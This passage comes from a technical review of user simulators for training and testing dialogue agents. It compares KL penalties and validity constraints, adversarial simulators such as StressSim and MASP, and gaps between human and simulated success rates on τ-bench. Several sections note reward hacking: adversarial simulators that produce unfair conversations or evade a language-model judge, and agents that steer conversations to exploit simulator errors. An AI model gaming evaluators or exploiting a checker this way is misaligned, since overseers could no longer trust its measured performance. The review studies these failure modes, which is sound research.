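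Other driving research doesn't anchor simulated cars to recorded human driving. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya et al., 2025) trained cars from scratch on thousands of scenes, with roughly human limits on what the cars could perceive and do. The cars nearly solved the full training set within a day. *TerraZero* (2026) also uses no recorded human driving. This approach may be easier for driving than for conversation, because lanes and physics already rule out most strange behaviour.

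### Why these results may not carry over to dialogue

The mathematics applies unchanged to dialogue, and so does the finding that partners trained without human data develop habits that people don't share. But the simulated players in Diplomacy and the simulated cars had goals of their own, and bizarre behaviour rarely helped them. A Diplomacy player who refuses to move loses territory, and a car that crashes never reaches its destination. Diplodocus could use a penalty weight as low as 0.0001 because the rules already penalised nonsensical moves. By contrast, a user simulator rewarded for the agent's failures gets the most reward by refusing to cooperate.

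These experiments therefore show that an anchor can teach a player human conventions, but not that it can restrain a player whose goal is to make someone else fail.

The KL divergence is also harder to calculate in dialogue. Diplodocus considered up to 30 likely moves for each player, and Cornelisse and Vinitsky's cars chose from 651 combinations of steering and acceleration. A program can calculate the divergence exactly over lists this short, but in dialogue it can only estimate the divergence from sampled text, which may seldom include rare behaviour.

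Research on adversarial traffic is closer to the dialogue problem, because it rewards simulated drivers for causing collisions. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) warns that an unconstrained adversary tends to create crashes the tested car can't avoid. A simulated customer who won't identify himself likewise gives the agent a task it can't complete. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) combines a reward for collisions with penalties for physically implausible or unnatural driving. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) sets separate reward values for invalid scenes, collisions the tested car causes and collisions it doesn't cause. A user simulator could use the same distinction and be rewarded only for failures that are the agent's fault.

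### MASP: an adversarial user with a KL penalty

MASP, the persuasion and negotiation system, appears to be the only dialogue simulator published in 2025 or 2026 that was trained with both a reward for blocking the agent and a KL penalty for diverging from a model of human users. Liu and colleagues first trained the simulated user to imitate people in recorded dialogues, then used the penalty, with weights from 0.05 to 0.10, to keep it close to that starting point.

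Liu and colleagues applied the bonus for rational resistance only to the charity-persuasion task. For emotional support, empathy and price negotiation, they set its weight to zero, so the KL penalty was the only explicit limit on the simulated user's behaviour.

Adversarial training did not make the simulated user start refusing everything, but it didn't make the user much harder for the agent either. In emotional support, the 4-billion-parameter agent that had only imitated people succeeded 46.7% of the time with the imitation-trained user and 39.0% with the adversarially trained one. In price negotiation, where the agent was the buyer, its success rate rose from 55.8% to 64.6%, so training the seller to resist had made it easier to bargain with.

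One possible reason is that the seller's reward depended on a model's estimate of its state of mind, not on whether it reached a deal or at what price. Liu and colleagues did not try other penalty weights on the same task or train the user without the penalty, so it is unclear from their results whether the penalty prevented a hostile user or the reward was too weak to produce one. They also did not test the agents with real users.

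RL-ADA, the bank-customer experiment, relied on a score for realistic language, and its customer model was not first trained to imitate real customers. Narayanan and colleagues report that this model sometimes drifted into playing the bank's employee, and that stronger instructions reduced the problem. A KL penalty for diverging from a model of real customers would strongly discourage this drift, because real customers almost never act as the employee.

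### StressSim: searching for the hardest valid conversation

A validity constraint asks whether each conversation is acceptable, without asking how common it is. The most developed example is StressSim, from *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, which came out in October 2026. It tests agents and does not train them. Each conversation gets the score:

**score = −(share of sub-tasks the agent completes) − 5 · (1 if the conversation is invalid, 0 if it is valid)**

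To be valid, a conversation must pass two checks, both of which rely on a language-model judge:

- **Information.** The user must state or confirm every fact the agent needs, and must do so before the agent supplies it.
- **Behaviour.** The user must sound natural, stay consistent, avoid excessive repetition, let the task progress and pursue the assigned goal.

The simulator's reward is between −1 and 0 for a valid conversation and between −6 and −5 for an invalid one. It therefore gets a higher reward for a valid conversation in which the agent completes everything than for an invalid one in which the agent completes nothing, such as one where the customer refuses to give his details.

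StressSim searches for better instructions and leaves the language model's weights alone. One part of the simulator tracks the user's goals, another plans the next turn, and a third writes the message. For each task, the search works as follows:

1. A language model writes several sets of instructions for the planner, such as telling it to mention a constraint late. The instructions can't contain facts about the specific task.
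2. The simulator holds a conversation with the agent under each set, and the system scores it.
3. The language model rewrites the best valid instructions, using the transcripts and a summary of what failed.
4. The search repeats these steps with the new instructions. It runs for four rounds and uses 20 conversations per task in total.

The researchers tried validity penalties from 2 to 10 and found that a lower penalty made the simulated user slightly harder and less often valid. This is puzzling because the published algorithm scores each set of instructions on one conversation, so any penalty above 1 ranks them in the same order. The differences may be noise, or may arise because the model that rewrites the instructions receives the scores.

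The next table gives results for two of the agents on 50 tasks per test. "Four out of four" is the estimated chance that the agent succeeds on the same task four times in a row. The success rates count only valid conversations, and the last column gives the share of StressSim conversations that were valid at the first attempt.

| Test and agent | One attempt, ordinary user | One attempt, StressSim | Four out of four, ordinary user | Four out of four, StressSim | Valid |
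|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ, Kimi K2.6 | 92.4% | 78.4% | 82.0% | 38.4% | 94% |
| MultiWOZ, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.0% | 85.6% | 91.6% | 62.0% | 100% |
| τ-bench retail, Kimi K2.6 | 55.2% | 27.2% | 32.0% | 0.0% | 92% |
| τ-bench retail, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58.8% | 38.4% | 32.0% | 10.0% | 100% |
| τ-bench airline, Kimi K2.6 | 40.8% | 34.8% | 20.0% | 7.2% | 94% |
| τ-bench airline, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38.0% | 28.8% | 24.4% | 7.6% | 92% |

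StressSim made all these agents less reliable, and nearly all its conversations passed the validity check, as did 90% to 100% of the ordinary user's. The agents still succeeded on many tasks at least once in four attempts, so most of these tasks remained possible.

The tactics also look useful for training. The most common one, holding back a detail until a certain point in the conversation, appeared in 48% of the MultiWOZ instructions and 34% of the τ-bench instructions. Another 8% of the τ-bench instructions used an early action to block a later one. Yusuf Rossi's conversation fails this way, because the first exchange prevents the second.

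Instructions found against one agent did not always work on another. Those found against GPT-5.4-nano reduced Gemini 3.8 Flash's four-out-of-four rate in the retail domain from 32.0% to 18.4%. They had no measurable effect on GPT-5.6-sol, but a search aimed at that model reduced its rate from 29.6% to 11.2%. This supports using a simulator that adapts to the agent, since a fixed set of difficult users can miss a particular model's weaknesses.

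### What the judge lets through

Two of the published failures show how much depends on the judge. In a retail conversation, the user asks to return a damaged office chair, then decides to exchange it instead and picks a replacement. The agent is clearly at fault, because it says it has made the exchange when its tool call exchanged the original chair for the same chair.

In a MultiWOZ conversation, the user books a restaurant for Sunday, then asks what time is available after 16:45 on Monday. The user means a train but hasn't mentioned one. The agent assumes the question is about the restaurant and moves the booking to Monday. It should have checked before changing anything, but many people would have misunderstood the question too. StressSim may be prone to such ambiguous messages because the component that writes them receives only the planner's output, not the conversation.

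Two people also judged 100 conversations by the same rules. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On overall validity, kappa was 0.68 and 0.84 between the judge and each person, and 0.84 between the two people. On whether the user had provided all the necessary facts, kappa between the judge and each person was only 0.34 and 0.74, mostly because the judge was stricter.

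In a test, a judge that is too strict is safer than one that is too lenient, because it keeps bad conversations out of the results. But this check shows only that people reading transcripts apply the rules in roughly the same way as the judge. It doesn't show that real customers behave like this, or that the judge would still catch violations by a simulator trained for thousands of steps to evade it. StressSim's short search tests the judge much less than such training would.

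The compute required is another obstacle to using StressSim for training. Its search needs 20 conversations per task before the agent learns anything, while a typical GRPO group has eight. Because the best tactics depend on the agent, a developer would also have to repeat the search as the agent changed. Training one simulator for all tasks might take less compute, but it would give up StressSim's separate search for each task.

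### Difficult users written by hand

Developers can also decide in advance which kinds of difficulty are acceptable. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, drew on marketing research and real chat logs to write four kinds of difficult user:

- **Unavailable service:** asks for something the agent's tools can't do, such as choosing a window seat.
- **Tangential:** brings up unrelated subjects and complains if the agent ignores them.
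- **Impatient:** gets angry after a failure or delay, and stays angry.
- **Incomplete:** writes very short messages or sends them half-finished.

To keep the task possible, the software splits the simulated user's goal into separate facts and keeps a list of those the agent hasn't yet received. If a message gets cut off, the missing facts stay on the list. The simulated user can't leave until it has provided every fact, or while the agent is waiting for confirmation. If a conversation still leaves something out, the software runs it again.

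The tangential user reduced success rates the most, by an average of 29% relative to a cooperative user, but the effects varied widely. On τ-bench, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate fell from 45.5% to 39.5% with the tangential user and barely changed with the impatient or incomplete ones. Combining impatience with tangents reduced it to 33.8%, although 97.7% of those conversations included all the necessary information at the first attempt.

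Training on conversations with these users also improved an agent. Shim and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter agent to imitate successful MultiWOZ conversations. With only cooperative users in the data, its average success rate across cooperative and difficult users was 78.8%. Adding the four difficult types raised this to 86.9%, and its success rate with cooperative users rose slightly, from 91.6% to 93.5%. The test used the same types of difficult user as the training, so it doesn't show how the agent would handle types it hadn't trained on. The simulated users also didn't change while the agent learned.

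StressSim compares its method with versions of all four. The method produced lower four-out-of-four rates than any of them on τ-bench retail, but on MultiWOZ the unavailable-service user, which a person devised, was harder than the users StressSim found through a short automated search. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the unavailable-service user reduced the rate from 91.6% to 16.0%, while StressSim reduced it to 62.0%. Of the conversations with the unavailable-service user, 98% were valid at the first attempt.

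### Choosing a limit

A KL penalty needs a good model of how real users behave, and building one usually requires many recorded conversations from the same kind of service. The penalty then applies to every message, and nobody has to define acceptable behaviour. But it treats two equally unusual customers alike even if the agent ought to handle one and no agent could help the other, and the simulator gets more reward for playing the second. The simulator can also exploit mistakes in the model of real users. If that model began as an AI assistant and still assigns too high a probability to refusals, the penalty for refusing will be too small.

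A validity constraint needs a clear description of the user's goal and a reliable way to check whether the user has pursued it. It can allow a difficult customer who appears nowhere in the data, which a KL penalty would strongly discourage. But it doesn't limit how often the simulator plays that customer. In the earlier example, a rule against refusals would let an adversarial simulator give a partial answer every time, although only a quarter of people do. The simulator can also find conversations that pass the checks but are unfair, such as the one with the ambiguous question about Monday.

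A strict rule can also exclude real behaviour. When Gul and colleagues ran UserLM-2.0's validity checks on real conversations, about one in five failed. Some customers refuse to identify themselves, and an agent should learn to end such a call politely or pass it to a human. A developer could treat handling these calls as a separate task with its own definition of success.

The two limits can work together. If a rule removes refusals from the customer example and a KL penalty applies to what remains, the best simulator becomes:

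| β | Answers fully | Answers partly | Agent's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 39% | 22% |
| 0.25 | 46% | 54% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 88% | 36% |

Lowering β now gives the agent more practice with customers it can learn to help, so an error in setting β does much less harm. MASP's charity task came closest to this combination, but its rationality bonus was small and the user could forgo it.

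During training, the agent should not learn from invalid conversations, because the failure wasn't its fault, but the simulator can learn to avoid them only if it is penalised. Dai and colleagues avoided this problem in SEAD by adapting only the choice of customer.

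## Whether realism makes the agent's task easier or harder

A KL penalty and a validity constraint are both based on the assumption that a more realistic simulator is less challenging for the agent. But most developers start with a general-purpose language model trained to be helpful, and a helpful simulated customer may be easier to serve than a real one. If so, making the simulator more realistic also makes the agent's task harder, and realism and challenge conflict much less than they seem to.

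These views predict different results when the same agent serves people and simulated users on the same tasks. Three research groups have made that comparison on τ-bench.

### Success rates with people and with simulators

In the largest study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, Zhou and colleagues had US residents play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks. The participants read the instructions a simulator would normally receive, then chatted with a GPT-5.2 agent. Three separate groups covered every task. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the easiest one.

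Phan and colleagues, who trained the MIMESIS simulator on human conversations and examples of difficult behaviour, report a wider gap with newer models. Their agent was GPT-5.5:

| Who plays the user | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Real users | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4–84.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with no training as a user | 48.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, with no training as a user | 47.6% |
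| Simulators trained to play users, including MIMESIS | Within 10.3 points of real users |

Phan and colleagues seem to have reused the human rate in this table from Zhou and colleagues, who measured it with GPT-5.2, instead of testing GPT-5.5 with people. The two rates are identical, and the human reference scores elsewhere in Phan and colleagues' paper also match the earlier ones. If GPT-5.5 serves people better than GPT-5.2 does, the true gap is smaller than 19 to 21 points. At a human rate of 72%, for example, the gap would be 10 to 12 points, and a simulator that matched the old 63.6% would be too hard. Zhou and colleagues' comparison doesn't have this problem, because they used one agent throughout.

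In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap with an older agent, GPT-4o. They ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o also playing the user, then chose three tasks at each of the six possible scores, from no successes to five. The simulated success rate on these 18 tasks was 50.0% by design. With US participants as users, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. Switching the simulated user from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a larger difference, raising the same agent's success rate across all 115 retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%.

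The agent's success rate with human users also depends on who takes part. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White participants who mostly spoke Standard American English, and 39.4% with Black participants who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. The difference between the two dialect groups remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The agent succeeded with the simulated user about as often as with the Standard American English speakers, and much more often than with the African American Vernacular English speakers.

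### Why default simulators are easy to serve

Zhou and colleagues found that people say less at a time than GPT-4o. People used three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was also polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people.

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the human participant typed only a name and a zip code, and later couldn't say which order the purifier came from. The conversation took eight turns. When GPT-4o played the customer, it wrote in full sentences, specified the item and order when it confirmed the return, and finished in three turns.

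To compare simulators, Zhou and colleagues combined six scores into a User-Sim Index that runs from 0 to 100. Four measure how the user communicates, shares information, handles clarification and reacts to errors. The fifth measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's. The sixth is based on calibration error, which is the average absolute gap between simulated and human success rates across bands of task difficulty. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another.

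A simulated user can do badly on one part of the index and well on another. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for communication style, but its calibration error was 0.096, close to the 0.081 between groups of people. It sounded unlike a person but was about as hard to serve as one, which weakens the simplest explanation of the gap, that politeness and long sentences make the task easy.

A test of prompting shows how hard it is to correct a simulator one habit at a time. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. They compared this persona prompt with the default one on 50 tasks:

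| Measure | People | Default prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages that change the request or approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |

The persona prompt made the simulated user less polite, as intended, but also too uncertain and too reluctant to change approach. The success rates moved further from the human ones. So making a simulator look more human on one measure can make the task's difficulty less realistic, and a naturalness reward could have the same effect.

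### Where the trade-off begins

If a developer starts with a frontier model as the user simulator, the measurements mostly support the view that realism makes the agent's task harder. Making the simulator behave more like real users should lower the agent's success rate until it matches the rate with real users. Until then, realism and adversarial rewards both favour a harder user, and only a cooperative reward favours keeping the user easy. Beyond that point, an adversarial reward still favours harder users but a realism reward penalises them, so the developer has to choose between the two.

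The initial increase in difficulty can be valuable. Suppose every task had the same success rate, which real tasks don't. With the frontier simulators in Phan and colleagues' comparison, 21% to 26% of GRPO groups of eight would contain only successes and give the agent no learning signal. At the 63.6% success rate with human users, only about 3% would. The difficulty target 4p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, would rise from 0.53–0.58 to 0.93, so a realistic simulator would already earn most of the available reward.

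But more realism should make the agent's task easier when a simulator starts out harder to serve than people, as the two small Qwen models did. All four specialised simulators tested by Zhou and colleagues, including UserLM-8B, were also harder to serve than people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated role-play instructions. For these simulators, realism and cooperative rewards both favour an easier user, while an adversarial reward would favour keeping the errors that make the agent fail.

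The effect of rewarding the agent's failures also depends on the reference model in the KL penalty. If the reference reproduces real customers accurately, the simulator is as hard for the agent as real customers are before any reward is applied, and rewarding failures makes it harder than that. If the reference is a prompted assistant, part of the reward's effect is only to offset the assistant's helpfulness. This also makes StressSim's results harder to interpret. The comparison was with an ordinary simulated user, so it is unclear how much of the drop in the agents' success went beyond what people would cause.

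A difficulty target can even favour users who are easier for the agent than real people are. Among Seshadri and colleagues' participants aged 55 and over, the reward 4p(1 − p) would be about 1.00 for speakers of Standard American English and 0.89 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Training a simulator on this reward would slightly favour imitating the group that the agent already serves better.

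How difficult real customers are for the agent also changes as it learns. Once the agent succeeds with nearly all of them, realism and challenge conflict again. The measurements show only that many developers' agents are still short of that point.

### The same success rate can hide different failures

Average difficulty is how often the agent fails, while the kind of difficulty is what makes it fail. Suppose an agent fails with 36% of real customers because they mention a second item too late. A simulator that invents an impossible requirement in 36% of conversations would produce the same success rate, but the agent would never learn to ask whether the customer wants anything else.

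In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded about as often overall with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) as with the simulator (50.0%), but the gap within difficulty levels averaged 11.7 points. Across all US participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of conversations on tasks where it had failed every simulated run, and in only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated runs.

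Some of this comes from how the tasks were sorted. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so tasks in the lowest group would probably look easier in a second set of simulated runs too. The fall from 60% to 39.0% is harder to explain this way. The agent averaged 67.8% across all retail tasks with this simulator, so chance alone should have raised the rate, if anything.

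Phan and colleagues' calibration errors support the same conclusion. The three frontier simulators had errors of 0.188 to 0.208, which exactly match their overall gaps of 18.8 to 20.8 points. That can happen only if a simulator makes no band of tasks harder than people do. Osim-8B, a simulator trained on human conversations, had a calibration error of 0.135, although its overall success rate was within 10.3 points of the human one. It must therefore have made some bands easier and others harder than people do, although part of that could be chance, since separate groups of people also differ.

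Conversations with simulated users also fail for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind, matched for difficulty. They attributed 48.9% of the failures with simulated users to the agent alone and 40.0% to the user alone. For failures with people, the figures were 24.5% and 62.2%. People misunderstood the task or followed only part of it more often than simulated users did.

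An agent can prevent some of these failures by checking details before it acts, but others are outside its control. As with the coin-flipping restaurant owner, more failures don't necessarily mean more to learn. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports a related problem with training agents on users who leave out information a task needs. On τ²-bench, 4-billion-parameter agents trained this way had a smaller drop in performance when tested with such users, but only because they performed worse with users who gave complete information.

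### Task errors and paid customers

τ-bench itself makes these comparisons less certain. Later audits found faults in some of its tasks and scoring rules, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. A task that nobody can pass lowers the human and simulated rates equally, so it makes the gap look smaller. A scoring rule that accepts only one outcome could make the gap look larger, because a person who agrees to a sensible alternative fails while a simulator that sticks to its instructions passes.

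Participants' judgments suggest that the scoring is a serious problem. After each conversation, Zhou and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had completed the task. Participants said it had in 70.6% of the conversations that the program scored as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those the program scored as successes. Some of them were probably mistaken, because they couldn't see the correct database. Even so, 63.6% is how often the program scored the agent as successful, which may be quite different from how often the agent would satisfy customers.

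Paid participants also differ from customers in ways that could bias the results in either direction. A participant can overlook a line in the instructions and ask for the wrong keyboard, a mistake a customer is less likely to make, so role-play may make people look harder to serve than they are. But participants have no money at stake and less reason to get angry or give up. Zhou and colleagues also used a language-model judge to discard conversations in which participants played their role poorly, which may have removed some of the most difficult behaviour.

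Few comparisons involve people who have their own goals. *VISTA* (2026) includes real customers of an education agent, but it tests whether simulated messages look human, not whether the agent succeeds as often with simulated users as with real ones. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used 351 real sessions in which people worked with agents on projects such as web apps and games. The simulator that best reproduced a reference ranking of agents was not the one that most resembled the users. They also altered simulators, for example by telling them to approve broken work, to test whether existing evaluations would detect the changes. Three earlier sets of measures each detected only five or six of the ten changes, and their combined scores were higher for the simulated users who approved broken work.

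### A measurement that could settle the question

A better test would compare individual conversations as well as averages. Kantharuban and Mueller (*CUEing User Simulators*, 2026) do this with 483 human conversations from the τ-bench study. They build a simulated version of each participant and give it the same task with the same agent. They measure whether the agent succeeds with the simulated version when it succeeded with the person. If both conversations fail, they check whether the fault lay with the same party (the agent, the user or the environment) and, if it was the agent both times, whether it made the same mistake. The simulation methods that scored best for resembling users were often not the best at reproducing these outcomes.

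Even a perfect simulator wouldn't match every outcome, because the same person might succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The right standard is how often two people with the same task get the same result, and measuring that requires several human conversations per task.

To find where the trade-off begins, researchers would need to test the same agent with a series of simulators, from a default assistant through a realistic one to an adversarial one, and with real customers who had their own requests and could say whether the agent had met them. They would then repeat the test with a weaker and a stronger agent. Suppose the success rate with the simulators fell to the rate with real customers. If the causes of failure also became more like those with real customers, realism would be adding useful difficulty. Otherwise, the simulator would only have become harder.

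## Whether human data can still guide the simulator once the agent has changed

Every realism anchor relies on recorded conversations, which show how people answered earlier agents. Suppose a shop's recordings come from an agent that asked for one detail at a time. After some training, the agent opens by asking customers to list every item they want to exchange and what they want in return. Nobody in the recordings answered a message like that. Some customers would write out the list, some would name one item and some would ask for a human, but the recordings can't show how many would do each.

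An imitation-trained simulator has to guess from the most similar messages it has seen, so it may give one short answer, as people did when the old agent asked short questions. A KL penalty then discourages the simulator from departing from that guess, even if the departure is realistic. A discriminator may classify a reply containing a list as simulated because no real customer in its data wrote one. Developers can retrain the discriminator on the simulator's latest output, but its examples of real conversations still involve the old agent. A validity constraint should work better after the agent changes, because the rule that a user must pursue the assigned goal applies whatever the agent says.

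Co-evolution makes the problem worse. With a frozen simulator, conversations become unfamiliar only as the agent changes, but a co-evolving simulator also introduces new user behaviour, which the agent responds to in new ways. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) points out that an assistant in training may steer conversations to where the simulator is unrealistic and exploit its errors. An adversarial simulator can likewise exploit the human model's poor guesses in unfamiliar conversations.

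### How small errors add up

Suppose a simulator has a 5% chance of writing an unrealistic message at each turn. If it recovers immediately, the average number of unrealistic messages grows in proportion to the length of the conversation. But an odd message also makes the rest of the conversation unlike the recordings. In the worst case, every later message is unrealistic too:

| User messages | Conversations with at least one unrealistic message | Average number if the simulator recovers | Average number if it never recovers |
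|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.0 | 7.8 |

Doubling a conversation's length doubles the average number of unrealistic messages if the simulator recovers after each error, and more than triples it if the simulator never recovers. If an unfamiliar agent raises the error rate to 10% per turn, 65% of ten-message conversations contain at least one unrealistic message, and the average without recovery rises from 2.4 to 4.1. In practice, the average should fall between the two cases, because the agent's next question can bring a confused simulated user back to the subject.

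The worst case matches a 2011 result by Ross and colleagues, recounted in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026), that an imitator's errors can grow with the square of the number of steps. The growth can be linear if an expert shows the imitator what to do in the situations the imitator reaches. For a user simulator, the expert would be a person who reads a simulated conversation and writes what the customer would have said next.

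### Shoppers with a good agent and a bad one

Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026), in *ConvApparel*, tested whether simulators react realistically to an agent they haven't met. They paid 897 people to shop for clothes with a recommender, collecting 4,146 conversations. A helpful agent handled about 80% of the tasks, and the rest went to one that misread keywords, strayed off topic and used a weaker search. The average frustration rating rose from 0.06 with the helpful agent to 0.16 with the unhelpful one, and satisfaction fell from 0.38 to 0.23.

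The researchers compared three simulators. One had only written instructions, and another used in-context learning, with the three most similar human conversations included in its prompt at each turn. The third was a Gemini model fine-tuned to imitate the shoppers. The last two used only human conversations with the good agent. All three simulators then talked with the bad agent.

The prompted simulator stayed unnaturally polite and patient, according to Google's summary of the work (Meshi and Goldman, 2026). The other two showed more frustration, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. The next table gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between each simulator's behaviour and that of people with the bad agent. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

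| Behaviour | Prompted | In-context learning | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.872 | 0.649 | **0.436** |
| Number of words | 0.755 | 0.557 | **0.154** |
| Stating preferences | 0.838 | 0.500 | **0.243** |
| Accepting recommendations | 0.201 | 0.102 | **0.015** |
| Rejecting recommendations | 0.115 | **0.028** | 0.088 |

For comparison, two groups of people who used the good agent differed by at most 0.095 on any measure. The paper's text says in-context learning generalized better than fine-tuning on 8 of 11 measures, but its published figures show the reverse.

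These results are encouraging for imitation, since human data from one agent helped the simulator respond to a very different one. But when talking with the bad agent, the simulator fine-tuned on the full dataset was further from people on most measures than the one fine-tuned only on conversations with the good agent. If missing data were the main source of error, the extra conversations should have helped. Differences between training runs may have mattered more.

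The evidence on frustration is also weaker than it looks, because a language model rated frustration from the transcripts, and its ratings correlated at only about 0.17 with the participants' own reports. People who read the transcripts did no better, at 0.12. The conversations averaged under four turns, which left little room for errors to build up.

An agent in training should normally get better, so the reverse test is closer to co-evolution. Meshi and colleagues gave the in-context simulator only conversations with the bad agent and tested it with the good one. The in-context simulator was closer to people than the prompted simulator on 9 of 11 measures. Neither test covers an agent that has learned to exploit the simulator.

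### Nine familiar agents and four new ones

Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, used a larger set of shopping agents, each with its own instructions and style. They trained simulators on people's conversations with nine agents and tested them with four others.

The simulators differed in where their description of the user came from and in whether they could read the agent's instructions. A *static* simulator received a summary of the whole conversation, which a language model had written afterwards. Before each message, a *dynamic* simulator instead predicted the user's current mood, mental effort and intention from the conversation so far, without a summary.

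Static summaries are a problem because they reflect the old agent's behavior. Suppose shoppers buy item A 80% of the time when an agent recommends it, and item B 20% of the time. If the old agent recommended each equally often, half of its conversations ended in a purchase. If a developer then labels half of the simulated shoppers "buys" and half "leaves", a new agent that always recommends A will still sell to only 50% of them, although it would sell to 80% of real shoppers. This is as bad for training as the restaurant owner who flips a coin before the call, because the agent gets no reward for improving.

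To measure how errors grew, Tennenholtz and colleagues calculated how much the total number of words varied between simulated users, then divided that variance by the human variance. A value of 1 is a perfect match:

| Simulator | 2 turns | 3 turns | 4 turns | 5 turns | 6 or more | Average growth per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, can't read the agent's instructions | 1.76 | 2.36 | 3.52 | 4.89 | 7.19 | 42% |
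| Static, can read them | 1.28 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.81 | 2.14 | 14% |
| Dynamic, can't read them | 1.14 | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.44 | 6% |
| Dynamic, can read them | 1.03 | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1% |

The static simulator that couldn't read the agent's instructions wrote too much with a terse agent (25.4 words per turn) and too little with a long-winded one (8.8). People wrote about 12 words per turn with either agent. This static simulator also expressed negative feelings in 26.8% of cases with the terse agent, compared with 11.9% for people and 12.2% for the best simulator.

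Much of the sevenfold variance comes from the static summaries, so it overstates how quickly human data in general go out of date. The dynamic simulator without access to the agent's instructions is a better guide to ordinary imitation, and its variance was 44% too high in the longest conversations. A developer can avoid most of the damage by describing simulated users through traits they have before the conversation starts, such as having little patience, and not through outcomes, such as ending up frustrated.

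Letting the simulator read the agent's instructions would help less during reinforcement learning. Training changes the agent's weights but often not its instructions, so the simulator would read the same text while the agent's behaviour changed. For agents whose instructions are hidden, Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest a "policy card", a short summary of the agent's observed behaviour. A developer could rewrite this card at every checkpoint, but nobody has tested whether that keeps a co-evolving simulator accurate.

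### Training on the simulator's own conversations

Ordinary imitation trains a simulator to continue real conversations, but in use the simulator has to continue conversations that contain its own earlier messages. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this mismatch with 8,040 real customer-service sessions in which merchants tried to obtain a customer's contact details. The simulator first learns to imitate the customers. It then holds whole conversations with a fixed assistant, and its reward is based on comparing each one with the real customer's session.

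Before each message, the simulator gives a score for how interested the customer is. Part of the reward depends on whether the final score matches the real customer's. Another part compares the whole sequence of scores:

trajectory reward = η · exp(−α · (D + β · |difference in length|) / T)

D is the total gap between the two sequences after they are aligned to let one customer change their mind more slowly than the other. T is the number of turns in the real session, and α and β are fixed weights. The factor η reduces the reward if the customer's interest barely changes.

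| Training | Customers who gave contact details | F1 score for predicting who would |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 12.2% | 33.2 |
| Without multi-turn reinforcement learning | 52.8% | 75.3 |
| Full method | 50.3% | 79.4 |

Among real customers, 51.2% gave their details. The F1 score combines the share of these customers the simulator identified with the share of its positive predictions that were correct. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning in general, and practice on whole conversations added about 4 points. People asked to pick the real customer from a pair were right 61.8% of the time when the other was the imitation-only simulator and 49.5% of the time when it was the full one, no better than guessing.

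This deals with unfamiliar messages from the simulator but not with a changing agent, because the agent stayed the same. If the agent became more persuasive, a real customer who once refused might now agree. The reward would still favour a refusal, because the customer refused in the recording. Without fresh recordings during co-evolution, the reward could therefore train the simulator to ignore the agent's progress, much as the static summaries do.

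*Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) describes a similar tension in training one language model to imitate another. The student's own text is the most relevant practice material, but the teacher's guidance is less reliable on it. Likewise, a co-evolving simulator most needs human guidance in conversations that people have never had.

The trained TRACER simulator did work with new assistants in one test. Chen and colleagues had it play customers in conversations with seven language models, then ranked the models by how often the customers gave their details. The ranking correlated closely (0.955) with one from people who played the same customers. This is good evidence that the simulator can compare unfamiliar assistants, but its success rates could be inaccurate even if the ranking is correct. Chen and colleagues left training agents with the simulator to future work.

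### Searching for the simulator's mistakes

A developer can also look for the places where the current agent exposes errors in the simulator, then collect real data there. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, turn this into a game. Applied to dialogue, their objective would be:

**min over simulators ( max over agents | success with people − success with the simulator | )**

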